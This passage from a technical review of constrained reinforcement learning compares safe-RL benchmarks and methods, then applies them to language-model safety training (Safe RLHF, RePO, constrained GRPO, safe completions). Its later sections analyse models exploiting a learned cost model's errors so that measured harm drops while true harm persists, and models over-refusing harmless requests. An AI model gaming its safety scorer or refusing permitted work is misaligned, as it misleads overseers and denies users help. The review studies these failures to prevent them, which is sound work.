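| Velocity | Exceeding a speed limit | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O | PID control |
| Height | Rising above a low ceiling | Plain PPO | P3O | P3O |
| Lift | Putting a restricted foot down | P3O | P3O | P3O |
| Pathway | Stepping in hazards or falling | P3O | Plain PPO | Fixed penalty |

Seven of P3O's eight wins were on the four walking tasks, and all six of FOCOPS's wins were on the other four tasks. The pattern is clearer if costs up to 28 count as safe. FOCOPS then wins Goal and Push at every level, and CRPO wins Circle at every level and Reach at two levels.

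The form of the cost doesn't explain why FOCOPS did well on some tasks and badly on others. It did well with an indicator cost on Reach and a graded cost on Goal, but badly with an indicator cost on Velocity and a graded cost on Height. It had trouble with walking: on the easiest Velocity task, its return was 228, against 5,376 for plain PPO, and its cost was only 3.1. An agent that far below the limit is probably failing to learn for some reason other than the cost.

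Earlier results also make it unlikely that FOCOPS is inherently poorly suited to walking tasks. In its inventors' experiments, it had the highest return on five of six walking tasks with a speed limit. When Ji and colleagues trained it on a humanoid with a speed limit in Safety-Gymnasium, it reached 71% of plain PPO's return within the cost limit. In CRAX it reached 4%. Tomilin and colleagues tried alternative settings only on Goal, Push and Reach, none of which involves walking, so FOCOPS may appear better suited to navigation because of the settings they chose.

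The returns on Goal are also odd at the two harder levels. At level 2, plain PPO had a return of 30.0, while FOCOPS had 73.3 and Sauté RL had 61.3 at a higher cost than PPO's. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable return, so either plain PPO trained badly or the runs differed in something other than the method. Either way, FOCOPS's win at level 2 and P3O's at level 3 are less informative.

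### Why Sauté RL failed an easier test

Sauté RL passed CRAX's safety test, which requires the average cost to stay within the limit, in only six of 24 cases. The method is meant to meet a stricter standard, keeping every episode within the limit. Plain PPO also passed in three of the six cases, and the other three were all on Reach.

Discounting probably explains much of this. The CRAX version of Sauté RL discounted costs by a factor of 0.99 per step, while the test used the undiscounted total. If the software compared the discounted total with the limit of 25 without adjusting that limit for discounting, it allowed far more harm than intended, especially in long episodes. The third column gives the undiscounted total that a constant cost per step could reach under that limit, and the last two give the range of average costs across the three levels.

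| Task | Steps per episode | Plain total permitted | Plain PPO's cost | Sauté RL's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 200 | 58 | 74–106 | 6–13 |
| Lift | 500 | 126 | 59–136 | 50–107 |
| Goal | 1,000 | 250 | 97–193 | 94–191 |
| Circle | 1,000 | 250 | 45–99 | 46–97 |
| Push | 2,000 | 500 | 228–461 | 244–294 |
| Velocity | 2,000 | 500 | 607–1,245 | 221–481 |

Sauté RL's costs were all within the limits. On tasks such as Goal and Circle, where plain PPO was already below the limit, Sauté RL usually behaved like plain PPO. On Reach and Velocity, where PPO was above the limit, Sauté RL cut the cost sharply. This is an inference from the published averages. Tomilin and colleagues also found that the discount factor largely determined whether Sauté RL obeyed the limit. With a discount factor of 0.95, its cost was between 84 and 102 on the three tasks they tried.

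Correcting the discount would not have been enough. With a discount of 0.999, the agents were safe on Goal and Push but had negative returns. The penalty for exceeding the limit was only 1 per step, and raising it to 20 also produced safe agents with negative returns. None of the five settings gave a safe agent with a positive return on either task.

Sauté RL can work with other settings. In the experiments by Moghimi and Ávila Pires described earlier, it kept a four-legged robot within the same cost limit. The CRAX results are therefore better evidence that the method is hard to set up than that almost-sure constraints make agents unsafe.

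### Ordinary settings can reverse a ranking

FOCOPS lost its lead on Push after changes to settings unrelated to safety. The table shows returns on the easiest level after 300 million steps, averaged over three runs. The entropy bonus encourages exploration by rewarding the policy for keeping its choices random.

| Settings | PPO-Lagrangian | PID control | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 31 | 34 | 50 |
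| Clipping fraction cut from 0.3 to 0.1 | 81 | 81 | 82 | Not used |
| Entropy bonus four times as large | 70 | 70 | 75 | 29 |
| Learning rate doubled | 51 | 58 | 60 | 48 |

Any one of these changes puts all three PPO-based methods ahead of FOCOPS. Tomilin and colleagues also tuned FOCOPS's settings, but its best return was 71, after 500 million steps. With a clipping fraction smaller than the 0.3 used in the main CRAX comparison, the three PPO-based methods have almost the same return, so how they enforce the limit hardly matters. Their costs were 24.9, 25.1 and 25.9, so only PPO-Lagrangian would count as safe under the strict rule.

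Safety was much less sensitive to the settings than reward was. On Goal and Push, the costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PID control and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the limit under all but one of the settings tested. A finding that one of these methods meets its cost limit is therefore more likely to hold in another set-up than a finding that it earns the most reward.

Changing the underlying algorithm can also reverse a ranking. *HASARD*, which has the same lead author as CRAX, consists of six tasks based on the video game Doom. It compares safe methods built on PPO with the same methods built on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an older on-policy algorithm. At the first level, PID control had a higher return than the ordinary Lagrangian method on all six tasks with PPO, but a lower return on five of them with TRPO. On a task where the agent descends a cave without falling too far, both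 TRPO versions also had about seven times the cost of the PPO versions.

### How many runs are enough?

Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on the easiest level of each task to see how much chance affects the results. The confidence interval described earlier was about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. Published work often uses three runs.

More runs help less on hard tasks. With ten runs, the interval was about 5% on Goal and Circle but 30% on Push, Lift and Pathway. On the hardest tasks, it stayed near 30% even with 20 runs, because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful. A few runs can also agree by luck. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, so a researcher could not have told from the first three that the result was unreliable.

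Sauté RL's only win was on the easiest Reach task, where its return varied widely between two experiments. It averaged 176.6 over ten runs in the main comparison but 24.8 over three runs in the test of different settings, although the listed settings and number of steps were the same. P3O's return on that task was 98.6 in the first experiment and 31.4 in the second. These gaps are larger than most of the differences between methods, so a ranking from one experiment may not hold in another.

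### Earlier comparisons

The 2017 paper that introduced CPO found that CPO kept within its limits better than a Lagrangian method. Two years later, Ray and colleagues, who included CPO's first author, ran the first large comparison, on Safety Gym, and found the opposite. The table gives averages over 18 tasks, as percentages of plain PPO's figures.

| Method | Return | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
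| CPO | 78% | 59% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 3% |

Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO and inferred that their tasks were harder than those in earlier tests. But they left out CPO's predictor of future failures, one of the two safeguards described earlier. They ran each method three times and warned that their hand-tuned settings might not be the best.

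The Lagrangian methods were safer partly because they accomplished less. On the six tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's return was zero and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 5% of plain PPO's. CPO's return was 55% of plain PPO's, but it exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than plain PPO did, so none of the three learned to walk both well and safely.

Safety-Gymnasium gave CPO a better record on some tasks. Counting from the results that Ji and colleagues published in 2023, these methods had an average cost within the limit on the following numbers of tasks:

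| Method | Navigation tasks, of 20 | Speed-limit tasks, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 5 |
| PID control | 9 | 6 |
| CPO | 8 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 5 |

CPO's returns on the speed-limit tasks were also similar to PPO-Lagrangian's. CPO's poor reputation for safety therefore applies mainly to navigation. FOCOPS met most of the speed limits but failed most of the navigation tasks, which is almost the reverse of its pattern in CRAX. PPO-Lagrangian had the best record in navigation, but on six of the 14 tasks on which it was safe, its return was less than 10% of plain PPO's.

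Ji and colleagues also compared implementations of the same algorithm. On the humanoid speed-limit task, CPO reached 71% of plain PPO's return in their own implementation, 36% in a second and 5% in a third, always within the cost limit. Their implementations of PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS reached 72% and 71%. On this task, the choice of implementation affected return far more than the choice among these three algorithms.

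An algorithm can perform similarly in different software. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian ten times each in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, using the same four-legged robot and speed limit. In both, the agents finished with a return near 3,000 and a cost close to 25, although those in CRAX stopped improving after about half as many steps.

### Do the results extend beyond simple robots?

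Most of these task suites are closely related. Safety-Gymnasium extends Safety Gym, CRAX took several of its tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, and *GUARD* (2023), another suite, also builds on Safety Gym. Agreement between their results is therefore weak evidence about anything other than simulated robots.

*HASARD* tests a less similar kind of task, in which agents see only images from the game and must, for example, collect items without standing in lava or shoot targets without harming bystanders. Each method was trained five times, for 500 million steps each time. As in CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian often got little reward, P3O got more but exceeded several cost limits, and Sauté RL sometimes did little to reduce cost. In the cave task, Sauté RL's cost was 424, compared with 476 for plain PPO and about 44 for PID control.

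The results differ most for PID control, which most often performed best in *HASARD* but did so only once in CRAX. This may be because *HASARD* used a clipping fraction of 0.1, the setting that greatly improved PID control on Push. The fixed penalty had the best safe result in the easiest version of the cave, but this owed more to a lucky choice of weight than to the method. Cutting the weight there from 1 to 0.5 raised the cost from 2 to 399.

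In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained plain PPO and three safe methods on images from a camera on the robot and from one watching it from outside. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy from images, even without a constraint. On Goal, Push and Circle, every method earned less reward with the robot's own camera than with its usual sensors, and less still with the outside camera. Images also made the cost limit harder to meet. Rankings based on sensors that report the distance to each hazard may therefore not hold for agents that must find the hazards in images.

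The training schedule also affects results. In *HASARD*, a PID agent that trained on the easy, then medium, then hard version of an item-collecting task had a return of 18.8 on the hard version. An agent that trained for the same number of steps on the hard version alone had a return of 6.7. In CRAX, the same approach helped on some tasks but not on Goal.

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) is further from robotics, with nine industrial planning tasks such as running power stations, blending fuels and managing stock. In the power-station task, the agent decides which generators to switch on and how much each should produce. It incurs a cost for switching them on and off too quickly, changing output too fast or overloading transmission lines. The environment repairs many impossible plans before carrying them out and adds a cost for the violation, much like a safety filter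 with a penalty.

Several on-policy algorithms from OmniSafe did reasonably well on some of these tasks, but other tasks exposed what Ramanujam and colleagues call fundamental limitations. This supports the finding that performance depends heavily on the task. The suite also shows how much a comparison depends on what the designer counts as a cost. Failing to meet electricity demand reduces the reward in the power-station task, but it counts as a constraint violation in a related task about where to build new generators. A method that stays within its cost limit in the first task could therefore leave customers without power and still be scored as perfectly safe.

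### What the usual scores hide

Two agents can have the same total cost but spread it differently over time. Suppose each has 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. One enters a hazard 25 times for one step each, and the other stays inside for 25 steps in a row. Both just meet the usual limit of 25, but the second is worse if the harm builds up, as it does when a motor overheats.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure of such clustering. For each batch of training episodes, they calculate

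$$M=\max_{\text{episodes}}\;\frac{\text{longest run of unsafe steps}}{\text{steps in the episode}}$$

They then average the highest 10% of these values within each third of training. In the example, the first agent scores 0.001 and the second 0.025. Dividing by episode length also keeps an agent from looking safe just because its episodes end early.

The comparison covers five methods, with three runs each. WCSAC is an off-policy method that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes. The first two rows are from a simple task in which the agent must get close to the centre of a forbidden circle without entering it.

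| Task | Method | Cost rate | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden circle | CPO | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Forbidden circle | WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Point Circle | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Point Circle | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, but late in training WCSAC's longest violations lasted much longer than CPO's. On Point Circle, ranking the methods by cost rate gives the opposite order to ranking them by the length of their longest violations.

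The second comparison is somewhat unfair to TRPO-Lagrangian, because the measure takes the worst episode in each batch, and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch on that task while SAC-Lagrangian collected one. The worst of 20 episodes will usually be worse than a single episode, even if the policies are equally safe. In the first comparison, this bias works against CPO, which collected ten episodes per batch to WCSAC's one and still had the lower score.

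A policy with a low score can still be unsafe. On the forbidden-circle task, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest score late in training because it took a short route straight through the circle. Its final cost was 9, against a limit of 5, while WCSAC's was almost zero. The score therefore adds information about training but can't replace the final cost. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading the score together with the cost curve.

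Final scores also don't show how much a method violated the constraint during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods on the easiest level. P3O learned faster than PPO-Lagrangian and PID control on five of the eight tasks, but it had the largest violations of the four during training on every task except Circle. On Velocity, its cost exceeded the limit by more than 25 on average over training, although its final policy was safe. PID control exceeded the limit by less than PPO-Lagrangian during training on every task where either exceeded it, a difference that would not show up in their final costs.

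### What a fair comparison should report

Researchers should tune every method with similar effort on each type of task, including the settings it shares with ordinary reinforcement learning, and publish the tuning results. For example, a reader who saw only the Push results from the original settings would choose FOCOPS. Repeating a few tests with a second underlying algorithm, or checking new code against published results, would show whether a ranking depends on the software.

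Every results table should include plain PPO, which ignores the constraint, as a baseline. If PPO already meets the limit, as it does on the easiest Height and Pathway tasks in CRAX, a safe method that also meets it hasn't been shown to enforce the constraint. And when PPO fails to learn the task, the constraint may not be the reason for a safe method's low return.

Tables should list returns and costs as well as counts of wins, so that readers can tell a cost of 25.1 from one of 481. For methods that limit something other than the average cost, the table should also include the quantity they are designed to control, such as the share of episodes over the limit. Reports should state whether the software discounts costs before comparing them with the limit. If the agent will learn on a physical machine, reports should also give the size and duration of violations during training.

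Five runs are a reasonable minimum, with ten or more on tasks where some runs fail completely. Researchers should show each run's cost as well as the average. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and eight runs have a cost of 5 while two have a cost of 100. The average is 24, so the method counts as safe, but a designer who trains one agent has a one-in-five chance of getting a policy with four times the allowed cost.

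## What changes when the system being trained is a language model?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. Developers first train the model to predict text and then to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula described earlier. An algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model keeps the language model from producing strange text that happens to score well.

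The cost, the constraint and the algorithm all carry over to language models. The cost is the harmfulness of an answer, the constraint usually limits the average cost over many prompts, and a Lagrange multiplier balances harm against helpfulness. But nobody can write a formula for harmful text, so the cost function is a learned model. Harm during training matters less than it does for a robot, as long as the language model can't act on the world while it learns.

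### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) combined constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF in *Safe RLHF*. They first collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. Paid workers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked the answers in each pair once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply ranks higher than a refusal for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. Workers agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

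The helpfulness rankings train a reward model *R*. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together train a cost model *C*, whose output for prompt *x* and answer *y* gives the probability that a worker would label the answer harmful:

$$\Pr(\text{harmful})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-C(x,y)}}$$

A cost of 0 therefore means a 50% chance, and safer answers have negative costs. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of 0 or less. Since this is hard to guarantee, they limited the average instead:

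$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le d$$

PPO updates the language model, and the multiplier rises or falls with the average cost, as in PPO-Lagrangian.

"Safe RLHF" (2023) applied its whole procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. The share of evaluation prompts that drew harmful answers fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges also rated the answers as more helpful. These results don't isolate the effect of the constraint, because each round used new labels and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

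Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, none improved helpfulness and harmlessness together as much as the adaptive multiplier did. In theory a suitable fixed weight should exist, so a finer search might have found one.

The multiplier can oscillate here as it does in robotics. This matters because developers normally deploy the last model that training produces. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) damps the oscillation by using a prediction of the next change when updating both the model and the multiplier.

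### How very safe answers offset harmful ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts. The model's answer to one has a cost of −10, and its answer to the other has a cost of 5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 on the average, although the second answer is almost certainly harmful. If every answer had one of these two costs, up to two thirds of them could be harmful before the average exceeded the limit.

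Robots can also exceed a limit in some episodes and stay within it on average, but negative costs make the problem worse. Lowering an answer's cost from −5 to −10 cuts its chance of being harmful from 0.7% to almost nothing. That tiny improvement offsets raising another answer's cost from 0 to 5, which increases its chance of being harmful from 50% to 99%. The result could be a chatbot that refuses ordinary questions but gives detailed help with a few dangerous ones. An indicator cost would prevent this offsetting, because a harmless answer's cost could never fall below 0.

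### Rectified Policy Optimization

Peng and colleagues replace every negative cost with zero before averaging. Their method, RePO, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C(x,y))\big]$$

minus the usual KL penalty. In the example, the two costs become 0 and 5, so their average is 2.5 and the harmful answer is no longer hidden. This is the same idea as limiting only the excess cost of an episode, applied to each answer.

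In each batch, RePO separates the harmful answers from the safe ones. For safe answers, it optimizes only the reward. For harmful answers, it uses the reward minus λ times the cost, divided by 1 + λ to keep the update from growing. λ increases by an amount proportional to the average of the positive costs, so it never falls. The designer sets a maximum for λ. If some answers remain harmful, as is likely in practice, λ will eventually reach that maximum and act as a fixed penalty.

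The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. SACPO trains directly on the human comparisons, first for one goal and then for the other, without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

| Method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 7.5 | 42% | 22% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.2 | −6.9 | 77% | 46% |
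| SACPO | +2.9 | 4.1 | 54% | 25% |
| RePO | +0.2 | −12.4 | 91% | 69% |

The model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost well below the limit of 0, yet 23% of its answers were harmful according to the same cost model used to train it. RePO reduced this to 9% without making the answers less helpful. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its answers were harmful. Further training with a limit on average cost did not reduce the number of harmful answers, but training with RePO did.

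RePO also lowered the average cost much further, so some of its advantage may come from stronger pressure on cost overall. A version of Safe RLHF with a limit of −12 would have tested this, but the paper doesn't include one.

### More confidence in the average

A measured average can also fall within the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep some prompts out of training and use them for a final test. With *m* held-out prompts, the test calculates an upper bound on the average cost:

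$$U=\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here *C̄* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the measured costs, and *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution. For a 10% chance of error and a large *m*, *t* is about 1.28. The method, HC-RLHF, releases the model only if *U* is within the limit and otherwise reports that it found no solution. During training, it adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost, which makes the model more likely to pass this check.

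In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would occur only about 4% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues also tried five limits from 0 to −12, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12.

The guarantee still applies only to the average cost. Suppose half of 1,000 test answers have a cost of −10 and the other half have a cost of 5. The mean is −2.5, the standard deviation is 7.5 and *U* is about −2.2, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though half of its answers are harmful. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompt as in the test. That assumption fails once people start looking for wordings that get past the model's training.

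*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while it writes.

### Several limits at once

A model that refuses every request does no harm but is useless, so a designer may want to limit unnecessary refusals as well as harm. Much recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no critic. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

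That division can cancel the effect of a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose two answers to a harmful request have harm scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and the reward is 1 minus the harm score, minus λ times the harm score. The rewards are 0.8 and 0.4 when λ = 0, and 0 and −2 when λ = 4. GRPO standardises both pairs to +1 and −1, so raising the multiplier has no effect.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that with several constraints, changing one multiplier also changes the relative influence of the reward and the other costs. They therefore standardise the reward and each cost separately before combining them using the multipliers. They accept that this no longer optimises exactly the original Lagrangian, but it made training more stable in a small grid world with 1% limits on stepping in lava and on running low on battery.

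*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) tested this solution on a small model that answers questions about images. The limits were 10% for harmful answers to harmful requests and 10% for refusals of harmless ones. The cost came from a separate open model that estimated the probability of each event. Han also found that this second model overestimated refusals, putting their average probability at 18% when the labelled rate was 2%.

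A Lagrangian method stops adjusting the multiplier when the measured rate equals the limit, so the true rate settles at

$$\text{true rate}=\text{limit}-\text{bias}$$

To meet a limit of 10% with a bias of 16 percentage points, the true refusal rate would have to be −6%, which is impossible. The multiplier for refusals therefore kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, which worked against the limit on harm. Han corrected the scores using about 200 labelled answers per question. The table gives averages over three runs, tested on about 1,000 adversarial prompts.

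| Limits | Reward and costs | Scores corrected | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8.9% |
| 10% | Combined, then standardised | Yes | 10.2% |
| 10% | Standardised, then combined | No | 7.6% |
| 10% | Standardised, then combined | Yes | 4.8% |

The limits helped substantially only when both repairs were in place. The best version refused 4% of 100 harmless requests, compared with 1.3% for the model trained without limits. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harmful answers to 5.0%, but also made it refuse 25% of the harmless requests.

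Han also distorted the scores of a second scorer without changing how it ranked answers. Inflating the scores drove both multipliers to their maximum of 10. Deflating them switched the constraint off, and 12.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 7.5% when the scores were undistorted. A scorer that ranks answers well can therefore be unsuitable for enforcing a limit, as Li, Ruan and Geng argued about costs learned from preferences in robotics.

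### When the model learns to satisfy the cost model

Correcting the average bias does not correct the cost model's individual mistakes, and training pushes the language model towards them. The cost model in Safe RLHF classified about 85% of test answers correctly in its second and third rounds. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 answers, 500 of them harmful, and the cost model recognises 430 of those. If training replaces all 430 with safe answers, measured harm falls to zero, but 70 harmful answers remain. If these also earn high helpfulness scores, training will favour similar answers, and true harm can rise while measured harm stays at zero. The multiplier can't correct this because it depends on measured harm.

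The results for RePO are consistent with such over-optimisation. On Alpaca-7B, RePO cut the share of answers that the cost model used in training rated harmful from 56% to 4%, a 14-fold reduction. The share that GPT-4 rated harmful fell from 76% to 28%, less than a threefold reduction. These results do not prove over-optimisation, because the two evaluations used different prompts and GPT-4 was stricter even about the starting model. But they do show that a good score from the cost model used in training is weak evidence that another judge will find the answers harmless.

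The choice of constraint also affects this problem. Under an average limit, the algorithm stops lowering the measured cost once the average meets the limit. RePO keeps lowering it until the cost model rates every answer as safe. Safe answers can then no longer offset unsafe ones, but the language model has a stronger incentive to exploit the cost model's errors. Under either constraint, training favours helpful answers that the cost model wrongly rates as safe.

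Better cost models would help. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the cost model must score text by its meaning rather than by keywords. A developer can also collect new labels as the language model changes, as Dai and colleagues did between rounds. Han found that new labels were necessary even for the average, because the scorer's bias on harm changed during training.

The final test should use a judge that played no part in training, and people should check that judge. In Han's study, the automatic judge missed about 28% of the harmful answers among the 200 that one person labelled.

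### Agents that use tools

Language models increasingly act as agents that take many steps and use tools, which makes them more like robots. *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a medical practice using the records of real patients. The agent can question and examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, prescribe treatment or refer the patient to a specialist. At each step, a hard rule blocks actions that are out of order, such as treating before diagnosing, much as a shield does. The costs are wrong referral decisions and the price of the tests.

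The table shows the effect of training a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with ordinary GRPO and with the version by Girgis and colleagues.

| Model | Correct diagnoses | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals | Cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% | $445 |
| GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% | $438 |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% | $435 |

The constrained version was better on every measure, but the safety benefit is tiny. Only 201 test patients needed a referral, so the two trained agents differ by about three missed referrals, which could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues call the result far from clinically acceptable. They capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable, which also limits how strongly training can penalize errors.

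Larger models without this training still made many referral errors. Claude Opus 4.7 made the most correct diagnoses of the 16 models tested (70%) but missed 67% of necessary referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed only 40%, but it wrongly referred 72% of the patients whom a general practitioner could have treated. The benchmark counts both errors in one safety cost, so a reduction in one can offset an increase in the other, which a separate limit on each error would prevent.

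Other work on agents uses no limit. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains agents on one combined score that a language model gives to the whole sequence of actions. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), which teaches models to reason through imaginary tool calls, uses a gate. If an answer's safety score is below a threshold, its reward is only 0.2 times that score, however helpful the answer is. The gate applies to each answer separately, so a very safe answer can't compensate for a harmful one.

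### What the large laboratories are known to use

The clearest public account of a large laboratory's method describes no CMDP. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety policy allows, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. One model scores each answer's safety *s* from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness *h* from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

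$$r=h\times s$$

OpenAI confirms in GPT-5's system card that it used this training. A severe violation has a safety score *s* of 0, so it gets no reward however helpful the answer is. A high helpfulness score *h* can make up for a mild violation, though. A borderline answer with *s* = 0.6 and *h* = 0.9 gets a reward of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is more than the 0.5 for a perfectly safe answer with *h* = 0.5.

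To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and graded four answers to each. The version trained with the new method was safer than the one trained to refuse on requests that could serve either good or bad purposes, and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. The experiment doesn't show whether a cost limit would have worked better or worse than the new method.

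Girgis and colleagues note that Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, typically reduces helpfulness and harmlessness to a single reward. Chittepu and colleagues list Meta's Llama 2 among the systems that used rules of thumb to combine two reward models. All of these accounts are more than a year old, and the laboratories may have changed their methods since.

Multiplying the scores avoids tuning a multiplier and doesn't let one answer offset another. But the formula doesn't set an acceptable rate of harm, so a developer has to reach one by trial and error, as with a penalty weight.
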